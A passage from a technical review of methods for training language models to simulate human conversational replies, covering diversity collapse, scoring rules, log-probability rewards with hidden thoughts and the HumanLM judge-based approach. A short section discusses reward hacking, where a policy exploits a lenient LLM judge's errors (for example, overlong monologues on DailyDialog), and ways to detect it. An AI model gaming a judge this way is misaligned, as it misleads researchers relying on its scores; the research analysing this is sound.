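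Opinions can narrow in the same way. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took that side by default, even on topics they hadn't been trained on. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched that side. This would be a serious problem for a user simulator, which often gets its character from a prompt.

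These effects appeared with both SFT and reinforcement learning. That makes sense because the SFT examples all came from one side, so the target was one-sided too. SFT on real conversations keeps the variety of human replies only because the data contain it.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Many papers explain narrowing by the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the replies people give. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people say, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in the data. This behaviour is called mass-covering. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), mass-covering also makes a model fill the gaps between training examples with sequences it has never seen.

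The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, averages over the policy's replies. Omitting a human reply increases it only slightly, but producing a reply that no person would give makes it infinite. This is called mode-seeking behaviour, because a model that can't match the whole target distribution tends to settle on one of its peaks, or modes.

A policy that always says A has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only 0.92. If a policy instead copies people half the time and otherwise says D, which people never say, its forward divergence is only 0.69 but its reverse divergence is infinite. Log-probability therefore penalises a model heavily for missing human replies but only lightly for adding replies no human would give.

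The rearranged objective above contains a reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which measures the model's distance from π*, not from the human distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety under GRPO to the reverse divergence, but its own derivation shows that, with no KL or entropy term, the target is a spike on the highest-scoring output. A model that matched this target would give only one reply, whichever divergence was used to train it. If the target were the human distribution and the model could represent it, minimising either divergence would lead there.

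GX-Chen and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, arguing that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards. The monologues on DailyDialog also support the objection, because a policy that concentrated on the modes of human conversation would never produce them.

### Whether this counts as reward hacking

Gandhi and colleagues use "reward hacking" to describe their models' failure to capture the distribution of human replies. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, applies the term both to lost diversity and to the exploitation of unreliable reward models. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, list reward hacking among the explanations others have given for collapse, and argue that this explanation leaves out the main cause.

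Wang, Tian and colleagues define "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover both judge error and a wrong target, since in each case the proxy score rises while the true objective suffers. The word "hacking" suggests a loophole that a better judge would close, but even an accurate judge would give the top score to a policy that always says A, the reply a person is most likely to give. It seems better to keep "reward hacking" for judge error and to say that the objective has the wrong target when the scores are correct. DailyDialog probably involved both problems, since a monologue can exploit a lenient judge and also be more complete.

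### Proper scoring rules

The human distribution can be the best answer to a score if the score applies to the whole distribution rather than to single replies. Statisticians have studied such scores, called scoring rules, to assess forecasts. A scoring rule S(π, y*) takes a predicted distribution π and the outcome y* that occurred, and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if predicting a distribution p gives the highest expected score whenever outcomes come from p. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does as well.

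The SFT loss is minus the average log score, log π(y*). This score is strictly proper, so its expected value is highest only when the model's distribution π equals the human distribution p, where the forward KL divergence is zero.

A plain similarity score is not proper. If k(y, y*) measures the similarity of two replies, the average similarity of a policy's samples to the real reply is the expected reward again. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the policy that mostly outputs A scores 0.398, compared with 0.345 for perfect imitation.

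The repair is to subtract half of the average similarity between two independent samples from the policy, y and y′:

$$S(\pi, y^\star) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[k(y, y^\star)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[k(y, y')\right]$$

If k is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the expected score works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left(\pi(y) - p(y)\right)^2$$

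The policy affects the score only through the squared differences between its probabilities and the human ones, which are all zero only when the two distributions match. A policy that imitates humans perfectly now scores 0.173, while the one that mostly replies A scores −0.082 because the score penalises repetition.

Scores built this way are called kernel scores, an established name according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The energy score applies the same idea using distances instead of similarities. For a forecast of a single number, Gneiting writes it as the expected distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the expected distance between two draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an energy score to train a language model that produces vectors instead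 of tokens. They couldn't use the log score because such a model has no explicit probabilities.

The repair works only if the similarity measure is a proper kernel, meaning it is symmetric and behaves like an inner product of features. Completeness is not symmetric, because D contains everything in A but A contains only a third of D. With completeness in the formula, a policy that always says D scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and still beats the perfect imitation's 0.173. If k is instead the cosine similarity between lists of the points each reply makes, D's similarity to each of the three human replies is 0.58. D would still win without the subtraction, but with it D scores 0.08, which is lower than the perfect imitation's score.

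Jelassi and colleagues trained on a reward of this kind. Their reward was the similarity between the internal features of a sampled text and those of the reference text, minus the sample's similarity to the model's other samples. On programming tasks, the cross-entropy of the reference solutions fell to 0.207, compared with 0.289 after SFT and 0.774 after training on unit tests. Accuracy was 54.8%, slightly higher than with the unit-test reward. Oddly, this method beat SFT on cross-entropy, which is what SFT optimises. They attribute this to a version of their loss that approximates the KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. They didn't test dialogue.

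Another approach is to divide the reward for an outcome by how often the policy produces it. Sinha and colleagues show that a policy with probabilities proportional to the rewards is then a stable point of training. With the matching reward, the three replies would get probabilities of exactly 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With completeness as the reward, D would get half the probability.

### *Sample What You Say*: a distance turned into a reward

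Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, applied a kernel-based distance to GRPO in a simpler setting than conversation. The model reads a description of a distribution over a finite set of outcomes and outputs one draw. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually name the distribution and its parameters but couldn't sample from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

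A natural first idea is to score a whole group of samples by how closely their frequencies match the target. In GRPO this teaches the model nothing, because every sample gets the same reward and subtracting the group average leaves zero. Arabi and colleagues instead give sample i, with outcome $x_i$, the reward

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where q is the target probability and $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is the outcome's frequency among the other samples in the group. Before GRPO subtracts the group average, the expected update exactly follows the downhill gradient of the squared distance between the two distributions. The subtraction adds a small push towards fewer outcomes, which shrinks as the group grows.

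Suppose the outcomes are the three replies, and a group of 64 samples contains 51 As, 7 Bs and 6 Cs. Each A gets a reward of −0.79, each B gets 0.51 and each C gets 0.34. A's reward rises towards zero as A becomes rarer, whereas a fixed judge score would stay the same.

Arabi and colleagues measured error as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) minus the error a perfect sampler would show by chance. On five kinds of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training, the median error fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Choosing the best temperature for each target with knowledge of the right answer reduced it only to 0.478. Supervised training on the stated probabilities reduced it to 0.406 but damaged the model's general abilities much more, with its score on an instruction-following test dropping from 51% to 28%.

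The size of the reward mattered as well as its sign. A version in which the reward depended only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare did about as well on most distributions, but it failed on those with many rare outcomes, and conversation presumably has many.

Tests on opinion surveys were closer to imitating people. After the model trained on prompts that stated how a country's respondents had answered, its error fell by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds. When prompts left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them from context such as the respondent's country, its error fell by 56% to 69%. Simulating a survey respondent requires roughly this kind of inference, although these questions had at most six possible answers.

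Open dialogue is harder because nobody can supply the target probability of every possible reply, and because two sampled replies almost never match word for word, so counting replies is useless. Arabi and colleagues leave free text to future work and suggest a kernel that measures similarity between responses.

The missing probabilities may be less of an obstacle than they look. The chance that a randomly chosen person's reply equals $x_i$ is the target probability $q(x_i)$, so with an exact-match kernel, one real reply per context can stand in for $q$ and give a noisy reward that is right on average. A softer kernel gives the kind of reward that Jelassi and colleagues used.

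An LLM judge could in principle supply the similarities. For 16 candidates, it would have to compare all 120 pairs as well as each candidate with the real reply, more than eight times the usual number of comparisons. Its scores would also have to be consistent enough to act as a kernel, but with an ordinary prompt, even swapping the two replies could change the score.

### Telling the causes apart in a real run

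A fall in log-probability shows that a policy has moved away from human replies but not why. The most direct evidence of judge error comes from having a second judge score the same replies on the same criterion. Asking it which reply is better would be a different question. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes. If both rise while the log-probability falls, the target is the more likely problem. Two language models can share a weakness, though, so some human ratings are a sensible check.

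Entropy shows whether the policy has narrowed, provided that researchers group the sampled replies by meaning, since a model can phrase one idea in many ways. With only one real reply per context, the entropy of human replies is unknown, so the practical comparison is with a model trained by SFT on the same data. Low entropy alone doesn't identify the cause, because a policy that has found a phrase the judge overrates will also repeat itself.

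Temperature correction helps distinguish a policy that has become too confident about ordinary replies from one that has moved to different replies. It divides all log-probabilities by a constant T and renormalises, with T chosen on separate data to make real replies as probable as possible. For the policy that mostly says A, a T of about 16 raises the expected log-probability from −2.77 to −1.09, almost the best possible value. For the policy that mostly says D, no temperature raises it above −1.39, and even that value is possible only because the example has just four replies. In real language, flattening the distribution would spread probability over an enormous number of nonsensical replies.

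Real models won't recover as neatly as the policy that mostly says A. Temperature normally acts on each token, not on whole replies. In experiments by Arabi and colleagues, even the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error. A large recovery would still be good evidence that the policy had mainly sharpened.

Temperature-corrected figures for DailyDialog would help show how much of the non-thinking model's drop in log-probability came from overconfidence about ordinary replies and how much came from a shift to replies that nobody would give.

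## Rewarding the probability of the real reply

Gandhi and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no judge, the log-probability that the policy gives to the real reply. Training on this reward is the same as SFT when the model replies directly. When the model thinks first, the log-probability is hard to compute, so they had to train on an approximation.

### A sum over every possible thought

A model that writes a thought z before replying can reach the same reply by many routes. The total probability of the real reply y*, known as the marginal likelihood, adds them all up:

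$$\pi(y^\star \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Each term in the sum is easy to compute, but there are too many to add up, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁹ possible thoughts of 50 tokens. Averaging over a few sampled thoughts gives an unbiased estimate of the probability, meaning one that is correct on average. But training needs the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that samples therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters.

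Both groups get around this with Jensen's inequality, the rule that also made the judge-trained thinking model look worse than it was:

$$\log \pi(y^\star \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right] = \mathcal{L}$$

The new objective is the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the real reply. Estimating it involves sampling some thoughts, appending the real reply to each and computing that reply's log-probability. The policy doesn't have to write its own reply.

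The parameters θ affect this objective in two ways, because they determine both which thoughts the model writes and what it predicts after each one. Writing the average as a sum and applying the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z) + \sum_z \log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(z \mid x)$$

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the second sum is also an average over sampled thoughts:

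$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right]}_{\text{reply term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid x)\right]}_{\text{thought term}}$$

The reply term is SFT with a thought in the context. It raises the probability of the person's words after the thought the model has just produced. The thought term is reinforcement learning. It makes a thought more probable if the probability of the real reply after it is above the baseline b, which is the average over the 16 thoughts sampled for the same context. Subtracting b reduces noise without changing the expected update, because the probabilities of all thoughts add up to 1.

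### An example with two thoughts

Suppose the real dispatcher in the earlier 911 call asked "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and the model has only two possible thoughts. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Thought | Probability of the thought | Probability of the real reply after it | Reward (its logarithm) | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may be injured | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.92 | +1.56 |
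| The police will need a timeline | 0.75 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.52 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1375, and its logarithm is −1.98. The lower bound is the average reward, −2.48.

The thought term raises the probability of the thought about injuries. If an unrealistically large update raises it to 0.5, the real reply's overall probability rises to 0.225. If the reply term also raises the reply's probability from 0.40 to 0.50 after that thought and from 0.05 to 0.10 after the other, the overall probability reaches 0.30. The bound is then −1.50 and the true log-probability is −1.20.

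Other calls have the opposite effect, since half of the dispatchers ask about the time. Over many calls, the bound is highest when every thought leads to replies in the human proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best reply distribution is therefore the human one, as with SFT.

The bound discourages the model from committing to a reply in its thoughts, because the bound underrates a model that does so. The model does better under this objective if it uses its thoughts to work out what matters in the situation and leaves the choice of reply open. Tang and colleagues also train on a tighter bound, which averages the reply's probability over several thoughts before taking the logarithm and so penalises commitment less.

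### Results on DailyDialog

Training raised the mean per-token log-probability of real replies from −2.4 to about −1.3 within 100 steps. The final model reached −1.24, compared with −1.72 after SFT, so the typical probability of each token was 29% rather than 18%. Over a turn of average length, this difference makes the real reply about a thousand times more probable. The true gap may be slightly larger, because −1.24 is a lower bound and the SFT figure is exact.

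The cause of the gap is less certain. The training curve starts at −2.4, but Gandhi and colleagues report −3.56 for the untrained model and don't explain the difference. They say that refining the prompt had a substantial impact, so a better prompt might account for some of the lead over SFT. Running SFT with the same prompt and an empty thought would have tested this.

A later study, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), used log-probability rewards on the same Qwen model. Thinking helped on MATH, a set of problems with short answers, where the reference answers had an average log-probability of −0.44, compared with −0.69 after SFT without thoughts. On long free-form answers, thinking didn't help, and the model in effect stopped doing it, which turned the method into SFT. With the instruction dataset Alpaca, both methods reached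 −0.89, and the average thought shrank from 84 tokens to 17, including formatting. With mathematical proofs, it shrank from 226 tokens to 5.

One of their suggested explanations is that a long answer, unlike a short one, gives the model room to do the necessary computation internally while writing it. DailyDialog turns average under 15 tokens, so a real benefit from thinking is plausible there. The obvious check would be how long the model's thoughts were by the end of training, but Gandhi and colleagues don't report this.

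People chose the thinking model's reply over the real one in 49.75% of comparisons, against 47.25% for SFT. With 100 contexts and two annotators, the difference is five verdicts out of 200. Each win rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points, or 7 if the annotators' verdicts on the same context count as independent. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.5 points would take roughly 6,000 verdicts per model, so the human study is too small to show which of the two is better. The results do suggest that both are better than the untrained model, which had a win rate of 36.5%.

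Two published examples show what thinking might add. When a mother talks to a sick child, the SFT model suggests that the child should go to the doctor, while the thinking model offers to call the doctor and stay at home. When someone's cat has run away, the SFT model asks a question that the previous turn had already answered. Both mistakes come from missing something about the situation. Thinking should help with that, but two chosen examples are weak evidence.

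### What made training stable

Gandhi and colleagues list several practical findings, which they say came from trial and error and not from controlled comparisons.

- **No KL penalty.** Higher values of β made training collapse, and stable training required β = 0. This is less reckless than it would be with a judge, because the reply term pulls the policy directly towards human text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty kept thoughts long but made the results worse.
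- **Clipped rewards.** A log-probability has no lower limit. If one thought makes the real reply extremely improbable, its reward can outweigh the other 15 in the group, so the researchers capped extreme values.
- **A group baseline.** Comparing each thought with the others for the same context worked better than comparing it with a prediction made without thinking.
- **The current policy as scorer.** They computed the reward with the model in training, and needed neither a frozen copy nor a running average of its past parameters.

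Malformed outputs needed no special rule, because a thought with broken formatting makes the real reply improbable. The policy can't raise this reward by writing replies that appeal to a judge, since the scored text is always the real reply and the model writes its thought before seeing it. The policy can still memorise the training replies, so log-probability on unseen conversations is the figure to track.

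### Other methods that reward a reference's probability

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treated a thought as a hidden variable before this study did. It uses the gradient of the marginal likelihood itself, which requires thoughts that are probable given both the question and the answer. The method therefore stores one thought for each training example and keeps revising it at random.

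In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write short thoughts throughout ordinary web text, reinforcing those that made the following words more probable than the average thought did. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on such problems. The researchers point out that thoughts can help a limited model predict text better, but in principle offer no advantage to a model that already predicts it perfectly.

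In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues reward a thought for how much it raises the next token's log-probability compared with predicting the token without thinking, and they update only the thoughts. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of maths and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further training on the same data raised it to 30.9. The method also subtracts the average reward of each group of thoughts. Because the no-thinking prediction is the same for every thought in a group, it cancels out of the update, so each thought is scored relative to the others in its group, as in the DailyDialog study.

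In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriFree, which uses the reference answer's probability as the reward, rather than its log probability. They argue that giving a fixed weight to the term that trains the reply can teach bad reasoning. If the model concludes that there are seven apples when the right answer is six, it still learns to write "six" after that reasoning. VeriFree avoids this by weighting the term by the answer's probability.

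Using the plain probability as the reward is sensible when only one answer is right, but it would be a mistake for imitating people. The expected probability of the real reply is the same as the matching reward from the previous section, and the best policy for that reward always gives the most common reply. Taking the logarithm makes the human distribution the best answer. Dialogue also has no equivalent of the wrong number of apples. A dispatcher may think about the timeline and still ask about injuries, and the reply term has to teach the model that this happens. Wang and colleagues later found that a log-probability reward did worse than judge-based ones, but they had left out the reply term.

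The 2026 comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues shows how much the logarithm matters. On DeepScaleR, a harder maths set, a reward for exactly correct answers raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14% to 38%, but the mean log-probability of the reference answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55. The log-probability reward gave the same accuracy but raised the mean log-probability to −0.59. The VeriFree reward uses the plain probability, which was so close to zero on long answers that the model learned little or nothing from it.

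Other work adapts these rewards to general reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the reference answer's log-likelihood as a reward because a right-or-wrong verdict carries so little information, and *DARL* (2026) modifies a probability reward to encourage more diverse answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the NOVER method ranks the thoughts in a group by the reference's perplexity and gives a bonus for brevity only if the prediction also improves.

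### One recorded reply among many possible ones

Wang and colleagues object that both similarity rewards and log-probability train a model to match one reply out of many possible ones. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) states the problem formally. For each context, the data give the recorded reply a probability of 1 and every other reply 0.

The recorded reply is a random sample of what people say in that context, so the average gradient of its log-probability is the same as if the full human distribution were known. Having only one reply per context makes training noisy, but the target is still the human distribution, which isn't true when training on a similarity score.

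The noise is a serious problem when similar contexts are rare. A model of one person may have only a few dozen examples to learn from, in which case several replies per context would help a lot.

### Wording counts as much as meaning

Wu, Choi and colleagues (*HumanLM*, 2026) observe that someone who disagrees might say "not a good start" or "bad idea", and that a model trained on the exact words may learn that the person likes emojis but miss their opinion. *RLPR* (2025) reports that the likelihood of a whole answer is too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms.

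The log-probability of a reply splits into two parts, one for its meaning m and one for its wording:

$$\log \pi(y^\star \mid x) = \log \pi(m \mid x) + \log \pi(y^\star \mid x, m)$$

Suppose the real reply disagrees, and a model gives disagreement a probability of 0.9, with ten equally likely ways to express it. The model's log loss is then 0.11 for the meaning and 2.30 for the wording. No model could lower the wording loss on average, but one that gave disagreement a probability of only 0.1 would have a total loss 2.20 higher. The large wording loss therefore doesn't reduce the reward for getting the meaning right. In practice, though, style is easier to learn than opinion, and a small model with limited data may learn little besides style.

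Thoughts reduce the problem somewhat. All 16 thoughts in a group are scored on the same words, so subtracting the group's average removes most of the wording's effect on the score. The remaining differences depend mostly on whether a thought pointed to the right meaning. Another option is to collect the thoughts from people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a user simulator on users' own reports of why they sent each message, partly because training on replies alone may suppress a model's reasoning.

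Softer scores are riskier for dialogue. RLPR averages the probabilities of the individual tokens, which reduces the penalty for one surprising synonym. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) scores a generated answer by how probable it makes the reference answer, so near-equivalents get partial credit. That works for questions with a right answer, but in dialogue it is another reward for matching content, and a reply that lists every option could score well. Softer scores also put less weight on exact wording, which is part of what a user simulator has to imitate.

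### Bland replies and odd ones

Older dialogue models trained on likelihood were known for dull replies. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) found that a single reply such as "I don't know" made up about 30% of its baseline models' output. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) reports that researchers blamed the training objective, but also points to beam search, which searches for the most probable reply.

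Beam search alone could produce much of this. Suppose people say "I don't know" 10% of the time in many contexts, and the other 90% is divided among hundreds of specific replies, each less common. A model that matches people perfectly will then give "I don't know" the highest probability in all of these contexts. Always choosing the most probable reply, which beam search approximates, would produce "I don't know" every time. A user simulator should sample instead, because sampling produces it 10% of the time, as people do.

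Sampling exposes the opposite weakness, because log-probability only lightly penalises a model for giving some probability to things nobody would say. Even if only 1% of sampled tokens are odd, about 14% of 15-token replies contain at least one. On MATH, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability model solved 57% of problems when it always took the most probable token but 44% when it sampled, whereas the model trained on correct answers scored about 55% either way.

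Some researchers change the objective. *MixCE* (2023) adds a reverse cross-entropy term that keeps the model's distribution from becoming broader than the data's. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that objectives giving less weight to improbable tokens did better than log-likelihood where the model was already strong, but worse where it was weak. For imitating people, the benefit of ignoring improbable tokens would not be worth the harm, because it also teaches the model to ignore people's more unusual replies.

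Filtering a model's samples after generation does not change the training target. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, start from pretrained models that have had no assistant training. These models assign human text about the same likelihood as their own samples, as a faithful imitation should, but they occasionally produce replies that don't belong in the conversation. In a "tandem", the pretrained model writes several candidates and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. The tandem had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

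The assistant model is again acting as a judge, but here it has less power to distort the replies. Choosing among N samples can make a reply at most N times as probable as it was, whereas training with a small KL penalty can multiply its odds by millions. Always picking the politest of eight candidates would still make the simulated users too polite, so it is safer to use the assistant model only to reject replies that make no sense.

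## HumanLM: a judge that scores stance, emotion and content

Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained on exact wording can miss a person's opinion. Their alternative, HumanLM, trains on a judge's scores for how well a reply matches the real one in stance, emotion and content.

HumanLM is the best evidence so far that rewarding a model for similarity to real replies, as scored by an LLM judge, can work. It beat every other method on a large benchmark, and people who had written their own reply to a Reddit post picked HumanLM's reply as the closest to theirs more often than either alternative. But neither test measured whether the model reproduces the range of things people say, and the released version did very badly in a later test on chatbot conversations.

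### How the training worked

The model, Qwen3-8B, receives a profile of a user and something for that user to respond to, such as a news video's transcript or a Reddit post. Depending on the prompt, it then writes either the user's reply or a short description of one aspect of the user's state of mind. Wu and colleagues call these descriptions latent states because nobody can directly observe what they describe.

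| Latent state | What the model has to describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People change only when they have to |
| Goal | What the user wants the comment to do | Make fun of the poster |
| Value | What the user thinks should matter | Fairness matters more than efficiency |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a specific claim | Somewhat against a carbon tax |
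| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation with the government |
| Communication | Tone and structure | Blunt, with little explanation |

For each prompt, the model writes four candidates. The judge, GPT-5 mini, picks out one to three key points from the real reply, looking only at the relevant aspect if the candidates describe a latent state. It gives each candidate a match value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of the K key points, and a penalty P between 0 and 1 for unsupported or irrelevant content. The score is

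$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; C - P\right), \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i$$

GRPO then trains the model on these scores. The judge scores all four candidates in one call, against the same key points. If it scored them in separate calls, it could pick different key points or apply different standards, which would distort the comparison within the group.

The instructions also rule out some tricks that worked on DailyDialog. A reply that only copies the context gets zero, and the judge is supposed to penalise a reply that is much longer than the real one.

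Whether the penalty prevents hedging depends on how strictly the judge applies it. In the earlier example, 40% of people give reply A, so a policy that always says A scores 0.40 on average. Reply D, which joins A, B and C, scores 1 − P, where P is the penalty, so it scores higher than A if P is below 0.6. The suggested penalty is 0.4 to 0.6 for extra content that somewhat shifts the emphasis, and 0.7 to 0.9 for extra content that clearly changes the meaning. D could fall into either range. The more varied people's replies are, the lower the best single reply scores, and the larger the penalty has to be to prevent hedging.

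### Why use six extra scores?

Suppose the real commenter supports the poster and is angry. One candidate reply supports the poster cheerfully, and another attacks the poster angrily. Each matches either the stance or the emotion, so both might score 0.5. GRPO then treats them the same, and the model doesn't learn which part of each reply was right. If the model has to output the stance separately, "supports the poster" scores close to 1 and "opposes the poster" close to 0.

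This is a real problem, but mostly one of noise. Over many groups, replies with the right stance will score higher on average than those with the wrong one, so the model eventually learns the right stance even from a single score. The separate scores should make learning faster, but they don't change what the reply score rewards.

Wu and colleagues support their explanation by comparing versions of the model saved at different points in training on the Reddit data. With a single score, the saved versions all did about equally well on the latent states, which they take as a sign that the model was stuck. HumanLM's reply scores covered a range about twice as wide, and its state scores a range 23% wider, which they attribute to better exploration. However, any model that improves more during training will pass through a wider range of scores, so the comparison shows that HumanLM learned more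 but doesn't show that better exploration was the reason.

The judge also has to infer the "true" latent states from the real reply. This is reasonable for stance, which people often state outright, but much less reliable for belief, since a short YouTube comment rarely reveals someone's assumptions about human nature. Phan and colleagues train on users' own reports, which avoids some of this guesswork.

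### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark, Humanual, contains about 216,000 responses from 26,000 users in six datasets: YouTube comments on news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit comments on personal disputes, Medium comments on political posts, messages to chatbots, and emails from Enron. For all but the chatbot data, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each user's profile from up to 20 of their earliest responses in the training data, and the test posts were newer than the training posts.

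Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the test replies, using the same scoring rules as the training judge. The table shows the average over the six datasets, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Average score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 8.4 |
| SFT | 6.5 |
| SFT with synthetic thoughts | 8.6 |
| GRPO on the reply score alone | 10.3 |
| GRPO on the reply score alone, with thinking | 10.4 |
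| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 16.3%. This figure comes from comparing HumanLM with whichever other method did best on each dataset, then averaging the six gains. The gap between HumanLM's overall average and the next-best method's is larger, at 27%.

HumanLM's gains range from 36% on book reviews to 4.3% on chatbot messages, where it scored 6.08 and ordinary GRPO scored 5.83. Of the six datasets, chatbot messages are the closest to the dialogue that user simulators usually have to produce, so the gain is smallest where it would matter most for them. Across the 36 combinations of dataset and latent state, HumanLM had the highest score in 26 and tied for it in one. On chatbot messages, ordinary GRPO scored higher than HumanLM on belief, value and emotion.

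All of the scores are low, and even HumanLM's replies usually captured little of what the person said. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the same person could have replied differently. It's hard to say how much the scores could improve without knowing how a second reply from the same person would score.

Kang and colleagues criticise the benchmark's reliance on an automated judge, citing the DailyDialog result as a warning. Scoring HumanLM with different judges answers part of this criticism. If HumanLM had only learned to exploit GPT-5 mini's mistakes, its scores from Claude should not have improved so much. A third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also ranked it first on the political comments. HumanLM also did better on a simpler measure, the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of its replies and the real ones. Its average was 45.7, compared with 43.7 for GRPO with thinking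 and 42.5 for the untrained model with thinking.

About half of that two-point lead over GRPO comes from the chatbot data. HumanLM's figure there is 46.21, the same as its figure for Reddit, which might be a coincidence or a copying error.

All three judges rewarded similarity to one real reply, so changing the judge can't reveal a problem with that target. Wu and colleagues didn't report the log-probability of real replies, the measure that revealed the drift on DailyDialog. They left the diversity of simulated users to future work.

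### Is imitation really worse?

SFT came last on average, below even the untrained model. According to Wu and colleagues, its replies copied users' tone well but were often too long and took the opposite side from the real user. They think this confirms that imitating replies doesn't teach a model what users think.

Part of the gap could come from the measure, because a model that always gives the most common answer gets a higher similarity score than one that perfectly matches how often people give each answer. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would side with the poster, and the rest would side against them. A model that matches this split would disagree with a randomly chosen person from the group 48% of the time, while a model that always sides with the poster would disagree only 40% of the time.

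This can't explain why the replies were too long. Length is relatively easy to learn from examples, so overlong replies suggest that this SFT model imitated its training replies poorly. The test settings may have contributed. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which favours common continuations and can make a model ramble, and they blocked any repeated sequence of four tokens to limit degenerate repetition. Log-probabilities on the test replies would have helped to show whether SFT had failed to learn the distribution of human replies, or had learned it but scored lower because its replies varied.

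HumanLM's low temperature of 0.4 probably raises similarity scores by making the most likely replies even more likely, but it also makes the simulator's replies less varied than what the model learned.

The profiles reduce the harm from always giving the most likely reply. If they capture most of the differences between people, a model could give each user one typical reply and the replies would still vary across users. But the low scores suggest that a profile leaves much of a person's reply unpredictable, and the chatbot data had no profiles.

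### People compared the replies with their own

The human study makes the judge scores more meaningful because it tested similarity unusually directly. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, answered questions about their values and how they communicate, then wrote a reply of at least 40 words to a Reddit post about a personal dispute. The three models received a profile based on those answers and replied to the same post. The participants then compared the models' replies with their own.

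Of 111 participants, 41.4% rated HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with thinking and 27.9% for GRPO with thinking. Unlike the human win rates for DailyDialog, these figures don't come from comparisons against the real reply. Three equally good models would each win 37 comparisons on average, and HumanLM won 46. Its similarity ratings were also significantly higher than both other models'. Participants said HumanLM was more likely to share their stance and main reasons, without adding points they didn't care about.

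The result for GRPO with thinking is more worrying. On the Reddit data, training on the reply score alone raised the judge's score from 20.4 to 23.8, but people chose the trained model's reply 31 times and the untrained model's 34 times. That difference could be chance, but there's no sign that training made the replies more like what participants wrote.

HumanLM sounded only slightly more human than the untrained model. Participants rated 76.6% of HumanLM's replies "quite natural" or indistinguishable from a human's, compared with 72.1% of the other model's, a difference of five replies out of 111.

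Several features of the study make the result less certain:

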